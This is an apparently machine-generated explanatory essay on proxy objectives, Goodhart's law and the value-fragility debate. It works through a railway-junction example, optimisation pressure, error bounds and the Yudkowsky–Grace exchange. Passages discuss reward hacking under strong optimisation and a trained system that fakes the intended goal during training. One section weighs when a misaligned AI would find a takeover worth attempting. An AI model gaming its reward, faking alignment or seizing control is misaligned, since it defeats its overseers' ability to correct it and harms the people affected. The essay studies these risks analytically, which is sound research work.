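# Nearly Correct Objectives under Strong Optimisation

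## What does it mean for one objective to be close to another?

An objective is a rule that ranks outcomes from worse to better, usually by giving each a number. The objective people write down for a machine, an employee or a public agency is rarely quite the one they hold. A city that wants short commutes may reward average vehicle speed, because speed is easier to measure. Once somebody optimises a measure, it often stops tracking what it stood for, which is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the original version in 1975, about monetary policy. Artificial intelligence researchers now face the same problem, because they train systems on measurable stand-ins for human wishes and cannot make those stand-ins exact. Under strong optimisation, some errors in an objective are harmless and others ruin the result, and the size of an error is not enough to determine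 which.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two trains approach a junction, and an automated controller sets a switch for each. The operators want both trains to run straight on. Turning slows a train, and if both turn they collide. The values below come from that example. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that a controller which optimises nothing causes a crash one time in a thousand and produces the other outcomes equally often.

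| Outcome | Target value | Proxy value | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains run straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.333 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.333 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The *target objective* is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned want them ranked. The *proxy objective* is the function that the system optimises in its place. The *base distribution* gives the probability of each outcome before any optimisation. A specification, or a test that a system must pass, sets a condition for closeness to the target, and the functions that meet it form the target's *neighbourhood*. If the condition is agreement on at least three out of four outcomes, the proxy in the table is in the neighbourhood. The *safe set* contains every function whose optimisation, at a given strength, leaves the target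 value above a stated threshold. A controller that picks the outcome with the highest proxy value crashes the trains. Its *regret*, the target value of the best available outcome minus the value of the one obtained, is 0.9, the largest possible. At this strength of optimisation, the proxy is outside any reasonable safe set.

So the question is whether the neighbourhood lies inside the safe set, and whether the answer changes as optimisation grows stronger.

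### Two selections

Training, or the person who writes the specification, first selects one function from those close to the intended objective. The optimiser then selects the outcomes that this function scores highest. A test of closeness typically counts an error the same whether the function overrates or underrates an outcome, but the direction of the error largely determines how it affects the optimiser's choice. A function that underrates the crash does no damage, while one that overrates it enough makes the optimiser send both trains into the junction.

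*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. All 25 reached similar accuracy on data like their training data. Each model then picked the best of sixteen candidate answers from a language model. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. The preference data did not determine which reward function training would produce, and a search over only sixteen candidates was enough to turn the difference into different behaviour.

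A proof that some neighbourhood contains a disastrous function therefore concerns only what training *could* return. Cross and colleagues leave open how often training returns such a function, since they put no probability distribution over the functions in the neighbourhood.

### Ways to measure closeness

The strictest common measure is the largest error, meaning the greatest difference between proxy and target on any outcome. A bound on this error limits how much full optimisation can lose, but few real proxies satisfy one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the target by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so a definition based on the largest error leaves out the cases people worry about.

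Average error is far easier to obtain. It is the average difference between the two objectives over outcomes drawn from some distribution, such as a test set. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a low average shows the objectives are close only on that distribution, and optimisation moves the system to another one. The share of cases where the objectives disagree has the same weakness. Cross and colleagues use two forms of this measure, one that counts any difference and one that counts only differences above a tolerance.

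In the junction example, the measured closeness of the same two functions depends heavily on the distribution over outcomes. If all four outcomes count equally, the average error is 0.25, the functions disagree in a quarter of cases, and their correlation is −0.13. Under the base distribution, the average error falls to 0.001, the functions disagree in one case in a thousand, and their correlation rises to 0.99. The largest error is 1 in both cases.

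Correlation arguably describes how people actually choose proxies better than most other measures of closeness do. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and look for a quantity that rises and falls with their goal across that range. Their definition therefore fixes a base policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) and requires a positive correlation between proxy and target over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In a traffic simulator, average speed meets this definition as a proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under a standard model of human driving. But when they optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps. This raised average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely, while the drivers behind the stopped cars waited indefinitely.

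Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier studied this case in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using networks of different sizes. Small networks learned to merge by slowing the other vehicles slightly, and larger ones learned to stop the merging car. The researchers found that optimising a proxy could harm the target even though the two were strongly and positively correlated in most of their test cases.

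Another approach is to ignore numerical error and check whether the proxy depends on the right features. Suppose a restaurant's owners care about meals served and customer satisfaction. A *subset proxy* leaves out at least one of these features, for example by counting only meals. A *tradeoff proxy* increases with every feature that the target increases with, but may trade them off at a different rate, so that one extra meal makes up for a larger loss of satisfaction than the owners would accept.

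Finally, one can measure closeness by the length of the edit that turns one objective's description into the other's. People mean this informally when they speak of getting values "slightly wrong", but it predicts behaviour badly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a one-line instruction in a language model's prompt can change the model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

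Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a related but more exact measure. They use the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the target (the mutual information between the two). Any fixed-length message from which a system could construct the proxy must contain at least this many bits, so this is the minimum the designer must have communicated.

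Reversing the sign of the target is a good test for all of these notions of closeness. *Formalizing the fragility of values* describes this as essentially a one-bit change that yields the worst possible optimised outcome. By edit length, the reversed objective is therefore about as close to the target as a non-identical objective can be. It also depends on all the same features. It even carries full information about the target, since anyone who knows the reversed function can recover the original, so a high bit count can be necessary for safety but never sufficient. The correlation between the two is −1, which is a sensible result. Laidlaw and colleagues do not count the reversed function as a proxy, and tradeoff proxies exclude it too, because they must rise with each feature.

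The flipped sign is an extreme case, and *Formalizing the fragility of values* adds that small changes usually have small effects. If an objective is shaped like a smooth bowl whose lowest point is the goal, a slight change to its parameters shifts that point only slightly. *Value fragility*, the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation, therefore needs more support than the flipped-sign example.

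### A common scale

Numbers can be compared only if they share a scale, and values do not come with one. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of utility, a person's preferences among gambles determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely. Adding ten to every value or doubling them all changes no preferences.

Raw distance can therefore mislead in both directions, as Skalse and colleagues show with two examples. Multiplying a reward function R by a large positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the distance between the original and the scaled function can be arbitrarily large. For a tiny number ε, the functions εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders, even though the distance between them can be arbitrarily small. Wahi similarly observes that a proxy equal to the target plus a constant is numerically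 wrong everywhere but ranks every output correctly.

The remedy is to standardise reward functions before comparing them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which first removes certain differences that don't affect the ranking of policies and then uses correlation, which ignores scale. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues remove a wider class of such differences and divide each function by its overall size before measuring the distance between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to interpret one version, which ranges from 0 to 1. Near 0 the functions order policies almost identically, near 1 they order them almost oppositely, and near 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. Almost all reward functions are at a distance of about 0.5 from any given one. An objective picked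 at random would therefore tend to be unrelated to the target and would rarely be its reverse, even though a short edit can reverse an objective.

The choice of scale can change how often two objectives count as disagreeing, so a disagreement rate means little unless the scale is also given. Cross and colleagues put the junction's values on a calibrated scale, where 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best, whether or not either can occur. For another of their models, they instead rescale each function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescaling the junction's functions in this way gives values of 1, 0.78, 0.44 and 0 for the target, and 0.83, 0.50, 0 and 1 for the proxy. The two functions then disagree on all four outcomes instead of just one, although every preference is the same as before.

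### Optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how far an optimiser shifts probability from the base distribution towards outcomes that score highly on the proxy. The Boltzmann optimiser makes it adjustable. Write p(x) for the base probability of outcome x, g(x) for its proxy value and k for the strength of optimisation. The new probability of x is

p(x)·exp(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)·exp(k·g(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, every outcome loses ground to those with higher proxy values, and in the limit all the probability sits on the highest. Doubling g has the same effect as doubling k, so strengths of optimisation, like utilities, need a common scale before anyone compares them.

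In the junction example the formula gives these results:

| Strength k | Probability of a crash | Expected target value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Moderate pressure helps because it mostly moves probability from the slow outcomes to the good one. *Overoptimisation*, the range in which the proxy score still rises while target value falls, begins at a strength of roughly 17. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the target than the base policy. With their threshold, which is 0.67 here, the same proxy is inside the safe set at k = 20 and outside it at k = 50. It is also a *catastrophic proxy* in the sense of Cross and colleagues, because unlimited optimisation drives the target to its minimum whichever optimiser is used.

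Best-of-n sampling is a cruder optimiser that is widely used with language models. It draws n candidates from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. At the junction, best-of-16 crashes the trains 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 crashes them 63% of the time.

To compare different optimisers on one scale, researchers usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the base. This is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as the amount of optimisation done and gives the example of drawing samples until one lands in a chosen set, where the divergence is the negative logarithm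 of that set's base probability. Accepting only the top sixteenth of outcomes therefore gives a divergence of log 16, or about 2.8 nats.

Best-of-n is a little gentler than that. The usual formula for its divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Because the logarithm grows slowly, OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier work had claimed. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. At the junction, best-of-16 diverges by 1.1 nats. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that sampled outputs rarely repeat, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*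 (2024) argues that language models meet this condition because they have a vast number of improbable responses.

Many training methods for language models maximise expected reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues note that the exact solution has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser, with k equal to 1/β, so a weaker penalty means more pressure. KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, but not whether it has moved towards the good outcome or the crash.

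### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between proxy and target.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for lucky noise, and the target value falls short of what the proxy promised.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when winds exceed the design tolerance of the instrument that measures them.
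- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy without moving the target, like a teacher who alters test scores and leaves the pupils no wiser.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the story of colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection among outcomes, which is all that best-of-n sampling does. A causal failure requires an intervention that changes how the proxy relates to the target, and an adversarial failure requires another party with a stake in the measure.

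## Why might a slightly wrong objective lose almost everything?

The junction controller crashes the trains because its objective overrates one of four outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made a far larger claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use when they revise their moral views. The claim applies to anything that steers the future, but most of the debate since then has been about a powerful AI system with a nearly correct goal.

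Yudkowsky expects a future cut off from human values to be dull, and he argues for this by imagining the loss of one value at a time. He doesn't object to a future that is merely strange, and would welcome a civilisation of beings who look nothing like humans and enjoy things he could never understand.

### A future without boredom

A mind could have almost every human value but lack boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might then work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Even if all its other human values helped make that experience good, most people would regard such a future as a nearly total loss.

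Yudkowsky's next mind values the feelings that people enjoy, but not the things in the world that those feelings are about. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind does not value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would make the whole future worthless, but he doesn't say this of every dimension. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. So on his account, two sets of values can differ a great deal without disaster, provided they don't differ on those critical dimensions.

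Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent system would see endless repetition as pointless only if it had a standard by which repetition is bad, and that this standard exists in human brains. A system without it has no reason to change its goal. He also rejects the claim that every successful mind must develop boredom because boredom is useful. A pure maximiser of meal quality that is new to a city might try twenty restaurants to find the best one, but if the restaurants never change, it will then eat at that one forever. Evolution gave humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, and most possible maximisers would have no such desire.

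Whether losing one component means losing everything depends on how the components combine. Suppose variety, contact with reality and conscious experience each score between 0 and 1. If total value is their product, a zero on variety makes the total zero, but if it is their average, perfect scores on the other two still leave two thirds. Yudkowsky's examples favour something like the product, but they rely on readers' judgements of an imagined future, and a reader who thinks a perfect moment loses nothing through repetition can reject the first example. The essay contains little further support, and Yudkowsky says in it that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

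### How a search finds the errors

Most mistakes in an objective are not simple omissions. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a mechanism that would make other kinds of mistake dangerous too. An outcome can score highly on the proxy, U, because the true target, V, is high there or because U overrates it. Searching for high values of U therefore also favours outcomes where U exceeds V, even if the optimiser is not hostile.

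The article builds on the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis about choosing between uncertain estimates. In its example, a decision-maker has ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is correct on average. But if the errors are normally distributed and independent, the option with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time. On average, that option's estimated value is nearly $100, but it actually loses about $17. Picking an option at random would lose only $5 on average.

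More options make this worse, because the largest error among many options tends to exceed the largest among a few. Arbital infers that the problem should grow as AI systems become more capable, since a system that searches more possibilities can find smaller faults in its objective. A standard remedy is to discount a high estimate according to how noisy it is and how plausible such a value was beforehand. This would work in the example, where anyone who knew about the $100 errors would distrust those five estimates. However, it requires accurate knowledge of the noise, and a wide enough search will tend to find the options for which that knowledge is wrong.

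None of this shows that the loss must be large. Arbital concedes that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant in which proxy and target follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, outcomes four standard deviations above average on the proxy are, on average, two above average on the target. The target value is lower than the proxy score but still very good, and choosing the highest proxy score remains the best available strategy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, and here it reduces the gain without turning it into a loss.

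In a second example from the article, which turns out very differently, someone trains a system to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. A universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces scores highest, but it contains no happiness. Happy people would also smile more than usual, but their smiles would be perhaps one in 10^30 of the possible total. Maximising happiness would therefore still produce more smiles than average, even though maximising smiles produces no happiness. The junction has the same asymmetry.

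The difference between Garrabrant's example and the smiles suggests that a near-total loss requires an outcome of almost no value that the proxy rates above all the good ones and that the optimiser can reach. Overrating an outcome is not enough, because the error may be too small to change which outcome ranks first, or the overrated outcome may be good anyway.

### What value fragility does and doesn't claim

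Stated more fully, value fragility is a claim about two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after both have reflected on them. If something optimises the future very intensely for A's values, one should by default expect the result to be worth very little by B's. This may not hold if A cares a little about B's values for their own sake, if B is easily satisfied, or if B cares mainly about preventing suffering and so has no great objection to a universe of paperclips.

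Whether value is fragile is separate from whether reflection brings people together. Two people with slightly different temperaments might reach identical values through reflection, yet a future optimised for any other values could still be nearly worthless by their standards. Or they might end up with slightly different values that lead to similar futures even under intense optimisation. It follows that one person's ideal future would look nearly worthless to most others only if reflection fails to converge and value is also fragile.

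Value fragility is also not a prediction that an AI system will seize power. Suppose a future run by humans would already give a system 99% of the value it could ever get, so that its values hardly conflict with human values. If it could take control easily and by many routes, it might still do so for the last 1%. Fragility implies that humans would then get little from the future the system makes.

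If seizing power is difficult and might fail, fragility affects whether a system tries. Just as a future optimised for a slightly wrong objective may be nearly worthless to humans, a future that humans optimise intensely for their own values may be nearly worthless to the system. It then has little to lose by attempting a takeover. A system that expects to be fairly content in a human-run world has much less reason to take the risk.

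The argument depends heavily on *extreme* optimisation. This is easy to miss in the usual example, a machine that maximises paperclips, because paperclips are so far from human values that even a half-hearted pursuit of them produces almost nothing people want. The example is therefore a poor guide to objectives that are nearly right. A system that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest would mostly do the same things in ordinary work as one with slightly distorted versions of those concepts. Similarly, total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by welfare per person, agree about many everyday choices but disagree when an agent can create enormous populations. For values this similar, strong optimisation matters because it takes the agent to outcomes where they no longer agree. How strong the optimisation must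 be for a given difference in values is unknown.

### The comparison with faces

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. She says they show only that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero". She thinks this is an odd meaning for "fragile" and implies little about smaller disturbances. One could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face.

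A person writing down human values may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Modern systems make different mistakes because they learn from large numbers of examples. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits, which she did not select for quality, and says that such a generator almost never produces an obviously misshapen face, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. If a system learns human values as well as this one learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

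She also argues that humans presumably learn much of their morality from examples too, so some of the variation between people may have the same source as the error in a trained system. More data can reduce that error. She asks for an example of an objective that is close enough to human values to survive extensive training but is still disastrous. A slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, doesn't obviously qualify. If a whole region of objectives around the target is good enough, showing that training misses the exact target doesn't show that the result is bad. That depends on how large the miss is compared with the region.

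Grace makes an important exception for a system that realises it is in training and merely acts as though it had the intended goal. Its real goal could be almost anything, and nobody could judge how close it is to having human values from how well it imitates them.

That exception is related to the common reply that understanding a value differs from pursuing it. A paperclip maximiser could predict human moral judgements perfectly and use the predictions only to get more paperclips. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* goes further and expects trained minds to care about odd correlates of the training signal. The reply has less force against a design whose objective is the learned model of human judgement, because improving the model also improves the goal. The success of that design depends on how the model behaves when something optimises its output.

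Grace's portraits are weak evidence on that point, because an image generator produces samples that resemble its training data. An optimiser would instead look for the image that a face detector scores as most face-like. When researchers have searched without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they have often got noise and strange repeating patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* draws a similar warning from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. A network that seems to recognise birds may have learned a category that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

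Drawing a portrait from the generator is like running the junction's controller with no optimisation, when crashes are rare. The green face is a similarly rare accident, and a harmless one. But if a scoring function rated that face above every normal one, a strong optimiser would choose it every time. Grace has good evidence about sampling without optimisation, but Yudkowsky's boredom example is about strong optimisation.

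Defenders of the face comparison can answer that nobody has to search a learned model for whatever it scores highest. People who want realistic faces draw samples and get realistic faces. An agent with a value also may not look for whatever triggers that value most strongly. Someone who wants friends does not look for the object that would most excite the parts of the brain that recognise a friend. Still, samples from a model of human plans will mostly be about as good as human plans. A developer who wants much better plans has to select for quality somehow, which again means scoring plans and searching for high scores. The face comparison is therefore reassuring for systems that imitate their examples, but less so for systems built to outperform them.

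Faces are also unusually easy to check. Almost anyone can spot a missing nose at a glance, but nobody can reliably tell whether a plan for the next thousand years lacks something essential. If people mistake some terrible plans for excellent ones, a system that copies their judgements perfectly will make the same mistakes, and more examples of those judgements will not correct them.

### What the argument depends on

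The mathematical case for fragility is sound but conditional. Selecting on noisy estimates favours overestimates, and some proxies that are close to the target on most outcomes lead an optimiser to the worst one. The junction example proves the second statement, but Garrabrant's example is equally valid, and no theorem shows that every small error is ruinous. The mathematical task is to identify which measures of closeness rule out ruinous errors.

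Whether real objectives contain that kind of error depends on how they are learned. Training on a vast record of human life seems unlikely to omit boredom entirely, so Grace's objection is convincing on this point. It is much less clear that training prevents upward errors on outcomes unlike anything in the data, since few examples would correct them. A system could improve on familiar cases for years without resolving this. Training must also make the system pursue the values it has learned to recognise, and the portraits provide no evidence about whether it does.

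How much is lost also depends on the world in which the system operates. The boredom example assumes an optimiser with a fixed goal, control over nearly everything, and enough power to reach the extreme outcome. Several systems with slightly wrong goals might be no better, if each took a share of the universe and filled it with something as worthless as paperclips. But they might also limit one another, depend on human cooperation, or gain influence slowly enough for people to correct them. The same flawed objective could therefore cause a nearly total loss under the assumptions of the boredom example, but only a modest loss if systems were constrained in these ways.

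## What kind of closeness guarantees a good result?

Limiting the proxy's largest error is enough to rule out a disastrous result. If the proxy differs from the target by at most ε on every outcome, the outcome with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best available. To prove this, let V be the target and U the proxy, and let a be the outcome with the highest V and b the one with the highest U.

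- V(b) is at least U(b) − ε, because the proxy overrates b by at most ε.
- U(b) is at least U(a), because b has the highest proxy value.
- U(a) is at least V(a) − ε, because the proxy underrates a by at most ε.

Chaining these gives V(b) ≥ V(a) − 2ε.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose outcome A is worth 1.0 and outcome B is worth 0.8, and the proxy gives both 0.9. Then ε is 0.1, and an optimiser that happens to pick B loses 0.2. The same loss can occur without a tie. If the proxy gave B 0.901, the optimiser would have to pick B, and ε would be only 0.101.

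So an outcome more than 2ε below the best can never have the highest proxy value. At the railway junction, the crash is worth 0.9 less than the best outcome, so any ε below 0.45 rules it out. With an ε of 0.1, the worst possible result is that train 2 turns unnecessarily, which is worth 0.2 less than the best outcome. The proxy in that example has an ε of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because it allows a loss of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

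The guarantee holds however strong the optimiser is. Cross and colleagues define an optimiser partly by the condition that its expected proxy value never falls as its power grows. Given the limit on error, expected target value at any power is therefore at most 2ε below its level at any lower power, including none. Overoptimisation can still happen, but only within this limit. If an imperfect search returns an outcome whose proxy value is δ below the highest, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

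### Which errors matter

The proof uses the proxy's error at only two outcomes, the best one, a, and the chosen one, b. The proxy overrates an outcome x by e(x) = U(x) − V(x), and the loss is at most e(b) − e(a). Overrating the chosen outcome or underrating the best one can therefore cause a loss, but an error that is the same at both cancels out.

Eric Langlois works out the same idea for policies in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018). He uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each. A policy's return is its average reward over the states and actions it leads to. Langlois compares a policy built from an approximate reward with a reference policy that does well on the true reward, and splits the regret into three parts:

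1. how much the approximate reward underrates the reference policy;
2. how much worse the new policy does than the reference policy, according to the approximate reward;
3. how much the approximate reward overrates the new policy.

If the largest error is ε, the first and third parts are each at most ε. The second is at most zero when the new policy is optimal for the approximate reward, so the total is again at most 2ε.

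Langlois points out that this condition is stronger than the argument requires. The approximate reward must not be much too low on states the reference policy often visits, or much too high on states the new policy often visits. It can be far too low on states that neither policy visits. Suppose a proxy at the junction gives 0.9 when both trains run straight and 0 otherwise. Its largest error is 0.7, so the 2ε bound is useless, but optimising it still sends both trains straight and loses no true reward.

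*Bounding Goodhart's Law* therefore recommends underestimating the reward when information is missing. This is hard because the new policy tends to visit states with a high approximate reward, which is where overestimates do damage. A designer can't check the condition in advance on a fixed set of test cases. Correcting the reward produces a different policy that visits different states, so the designer has to check again.

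The condition on underrating is hard to check when the reference policy is the best one, because the best policy is usually unknown. But the reference policy could instead be the way people already behave. The theorem then guarantees that the result won't be much worse than theirs, and it could be better.

Langlois sketches a training procedure on this basis, which he calls very flawed and offers only as an illustration. People demonstrate a task and label their own actions with the true reward. The system fits a reward function that doesn't underrate those actions and finds the best policy for it. It then lowers the reward for whatever that policy does, except where this would underrate the human demonstrations, and repeats the process. A policy that survives many rounds should be no worse than the human one. However, the procedure lowers the reward for unfamiliar behaviour whether it is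 good or bad, so the resulting system may do little beyond what people have shown it.

### The wrong amount or the wrong thing

The largest error also doesn't capture a distinction that Langlois considers important. He contrasts giving the wrong value to the right things, which is "not too bad", with giving high value to the wrong things.

In a simple example, the states are points on a line, and the reward is 1 on one short stretch and 0 everywhere else. Two proxies can each have a largest error of 1 and lead to very different results. One puts the reward on a different stretch, so its policy goes there and gets no true reward. The other has the right stretch but gives 2 instead of 1, and its policy gets all the true reward available. Langlois expects Goodhart's law to matter more when rewards are sparse like this, because approximating the reward then means deciding what to value and not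 just how much to value it.

In this example the second proxy is the target on a different scale. Distances that standardise reward functions before comparing them remove this difference and can bound regret. But large errors can be harmless for other reasons. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) studies systems that choose repeatedly among options and learn from the payoffs. One standard algorithm, LinUCB, estimates payoffs with a linear formula and favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. If the formula is wrong by up to ρ, the worst-case regret after T rounds is ρT, a loss of ρ in every round. The paper gives examples where the error is larger than the gap between the best option and the others, yet total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

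A small maximum error is thus sufficient for a good result but not necessary. A designer who can't show that the maximum error is small can't conclude from this alone that the objective is dangerous.

### When the errors shrink to zero

The 2ε bound limits how much value an optimiser loses, but not how different its chosen outcome is from the best one. The maximum theorem, a result from mathematical economics, helps with this. Lecture notes from Columbia University introduce it with the example of how the purchases of a shopper on a limited budget change with prices and income. Here the proxy changes instead of prices and income.

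The theorem requires a compact set of outcomes. In ordinary space, this means a set that is bounded and includes its edges, so a sequence of outcomes can't run off to infinity or approach a point missing from the set. If a sequence of continuous proxies converges uniformly to the target, meaning their largest error shrinks to zero, and their best outcomes also converge, the limit is a best outcome for the target.

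To see why, suppose the chosen outcomes converged to b although another outcome, a, had a higher target value. Because the errors shrink everywhere at once, the proxy values of the chosen outcomes approach V(b), while the proxy value of a approaches V(a). Eventually a would have a higher proxy value than the chosen outcome, which contradicts the fact that each chosen outcome has the highest value under its proxy.

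A small error can still change the chosen outcome completely. If two very different outcomes have target values of 1 and 0.999, an error of 0.001 is enough to switch the optimiser from one to the other. The resulting world may be unrecognisable, but it is worth almost as much. So evidence that a slightly altered objective leads to a very different outcome isn't evidence of a serious loss of value, which value fragility requires.

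Even with a single peak, the chosen outcome can be further from the best one than the size of the error suggests. If the loss in target value is the square of the distance from the best outcome, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.02, and so a distance of up to about 0.14.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if the errors shrink at each outcome separately but not everywhere at once. Let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 to 1 and the target value be 1 − x, so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. Each proxy in the series copies the target but adds a spike just short of 1, tall enough to beat every other outcome. With each proxy the spike becomes narrower and moves closer to 1, without ever covering 1 itself. Every outcome eventually gets its correct value, because the spike either moves past it or never reaches it. But each proxy's highest-scoring outcome is inside its spike, so the choices converge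 to 1, the worst outcome. Someone who tested the proxies on any fixed list of outcomes would eventually see the errors disappear.

### Approximation and generalisation

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth concludes from the 2ε bound that Goodhart failures are problems of generalisation, not approximation. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to optimise, so a serious failure requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. If optimising the proxy loses an amount L, the bound implies that the proxy is wrong by at least L/2 at either the chosen outcome or the best one.

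Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails more like lumps of steel. Either measure would have been a reasonable guide to useful output for a factory making ordinary nails, but optimisation moved production to nails for which neither was.

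Wentworth also argues that such failures aren't inevitable, and gives an example from electronic security. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking information by radio, so they make sure the leaked signal has no correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had made the mutual information zero, the adversary could not have recovered anything with any statistical method. Wentworth calls a definition that withstands this much optimisation pressure a "True Name", and wants researchers to find such definitions for goals, optimisation and perhaps human values.

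The example proves that robust definitions exist, but it is a favourable case because the engineers could say exactly what they wanted to prevent, and zero mutual information expresses it without error. Wentworth himself is unsure whether human values have a True Name.

Wentworth made his point about generalisation in a comment on an essay about value fragility by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He said that most of Carlsmith's case for worrying about AI would survive with mild changes, but that it becomes crucial to distinguish agent A's idea of what would satisfy A's values from agent B's idea of it. These may be very different in a situation far from anything either agent has met. In the hardest cases, he said, there may be no privileged answer even to what A's values mean *according to A*. This is a serious problem for the bound as well, since ε is the distance between proxy and target,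 and there is no error to measure for an outcome if there is no fact about how good it is by the target.

I would put the change more strongly than Wentworth does.

The bound shows that whether the value fragility claim is true depends on what "slightly different values" means. The claim is false if the two sets of values are within ε of each other on every possible outcome, and ε is small on a scale that matters. It may well be true if they are close only on familiar outcomes, because nothing limits how far apart they are on other outcomes.

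### Where the guarantee runs out

A uniform bound on a proxy's error has to hold at every outcome, including those nobody has seen. In a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, the researcher Abram Demski called such bounds very unrealistic in many cases. He expects a proxy to be extremely wrong in a few situations, such as those where a system can fool the proxy entirely. He considers a low average error over the plans people might think of more realistic, but a maximiser may choose one of the exceptions. Theorems on average error confirm this worry.

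Obtaining a uniform bound by learning from examples can take a very large number of them. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers targets that a common type of neural network can represent. It proves that any training method which guarantees a given accuracy on every input needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth and with the number of input dimensions. To illustrate this kind of growth, a grid with ten values in each of 100 dimensions has 10^100 points. The theorem concerns the hardest targets in the class, and human values might be easier to learn, but a designer who relies on this needs some reason to believe it beyond good test results on familiar inputs.

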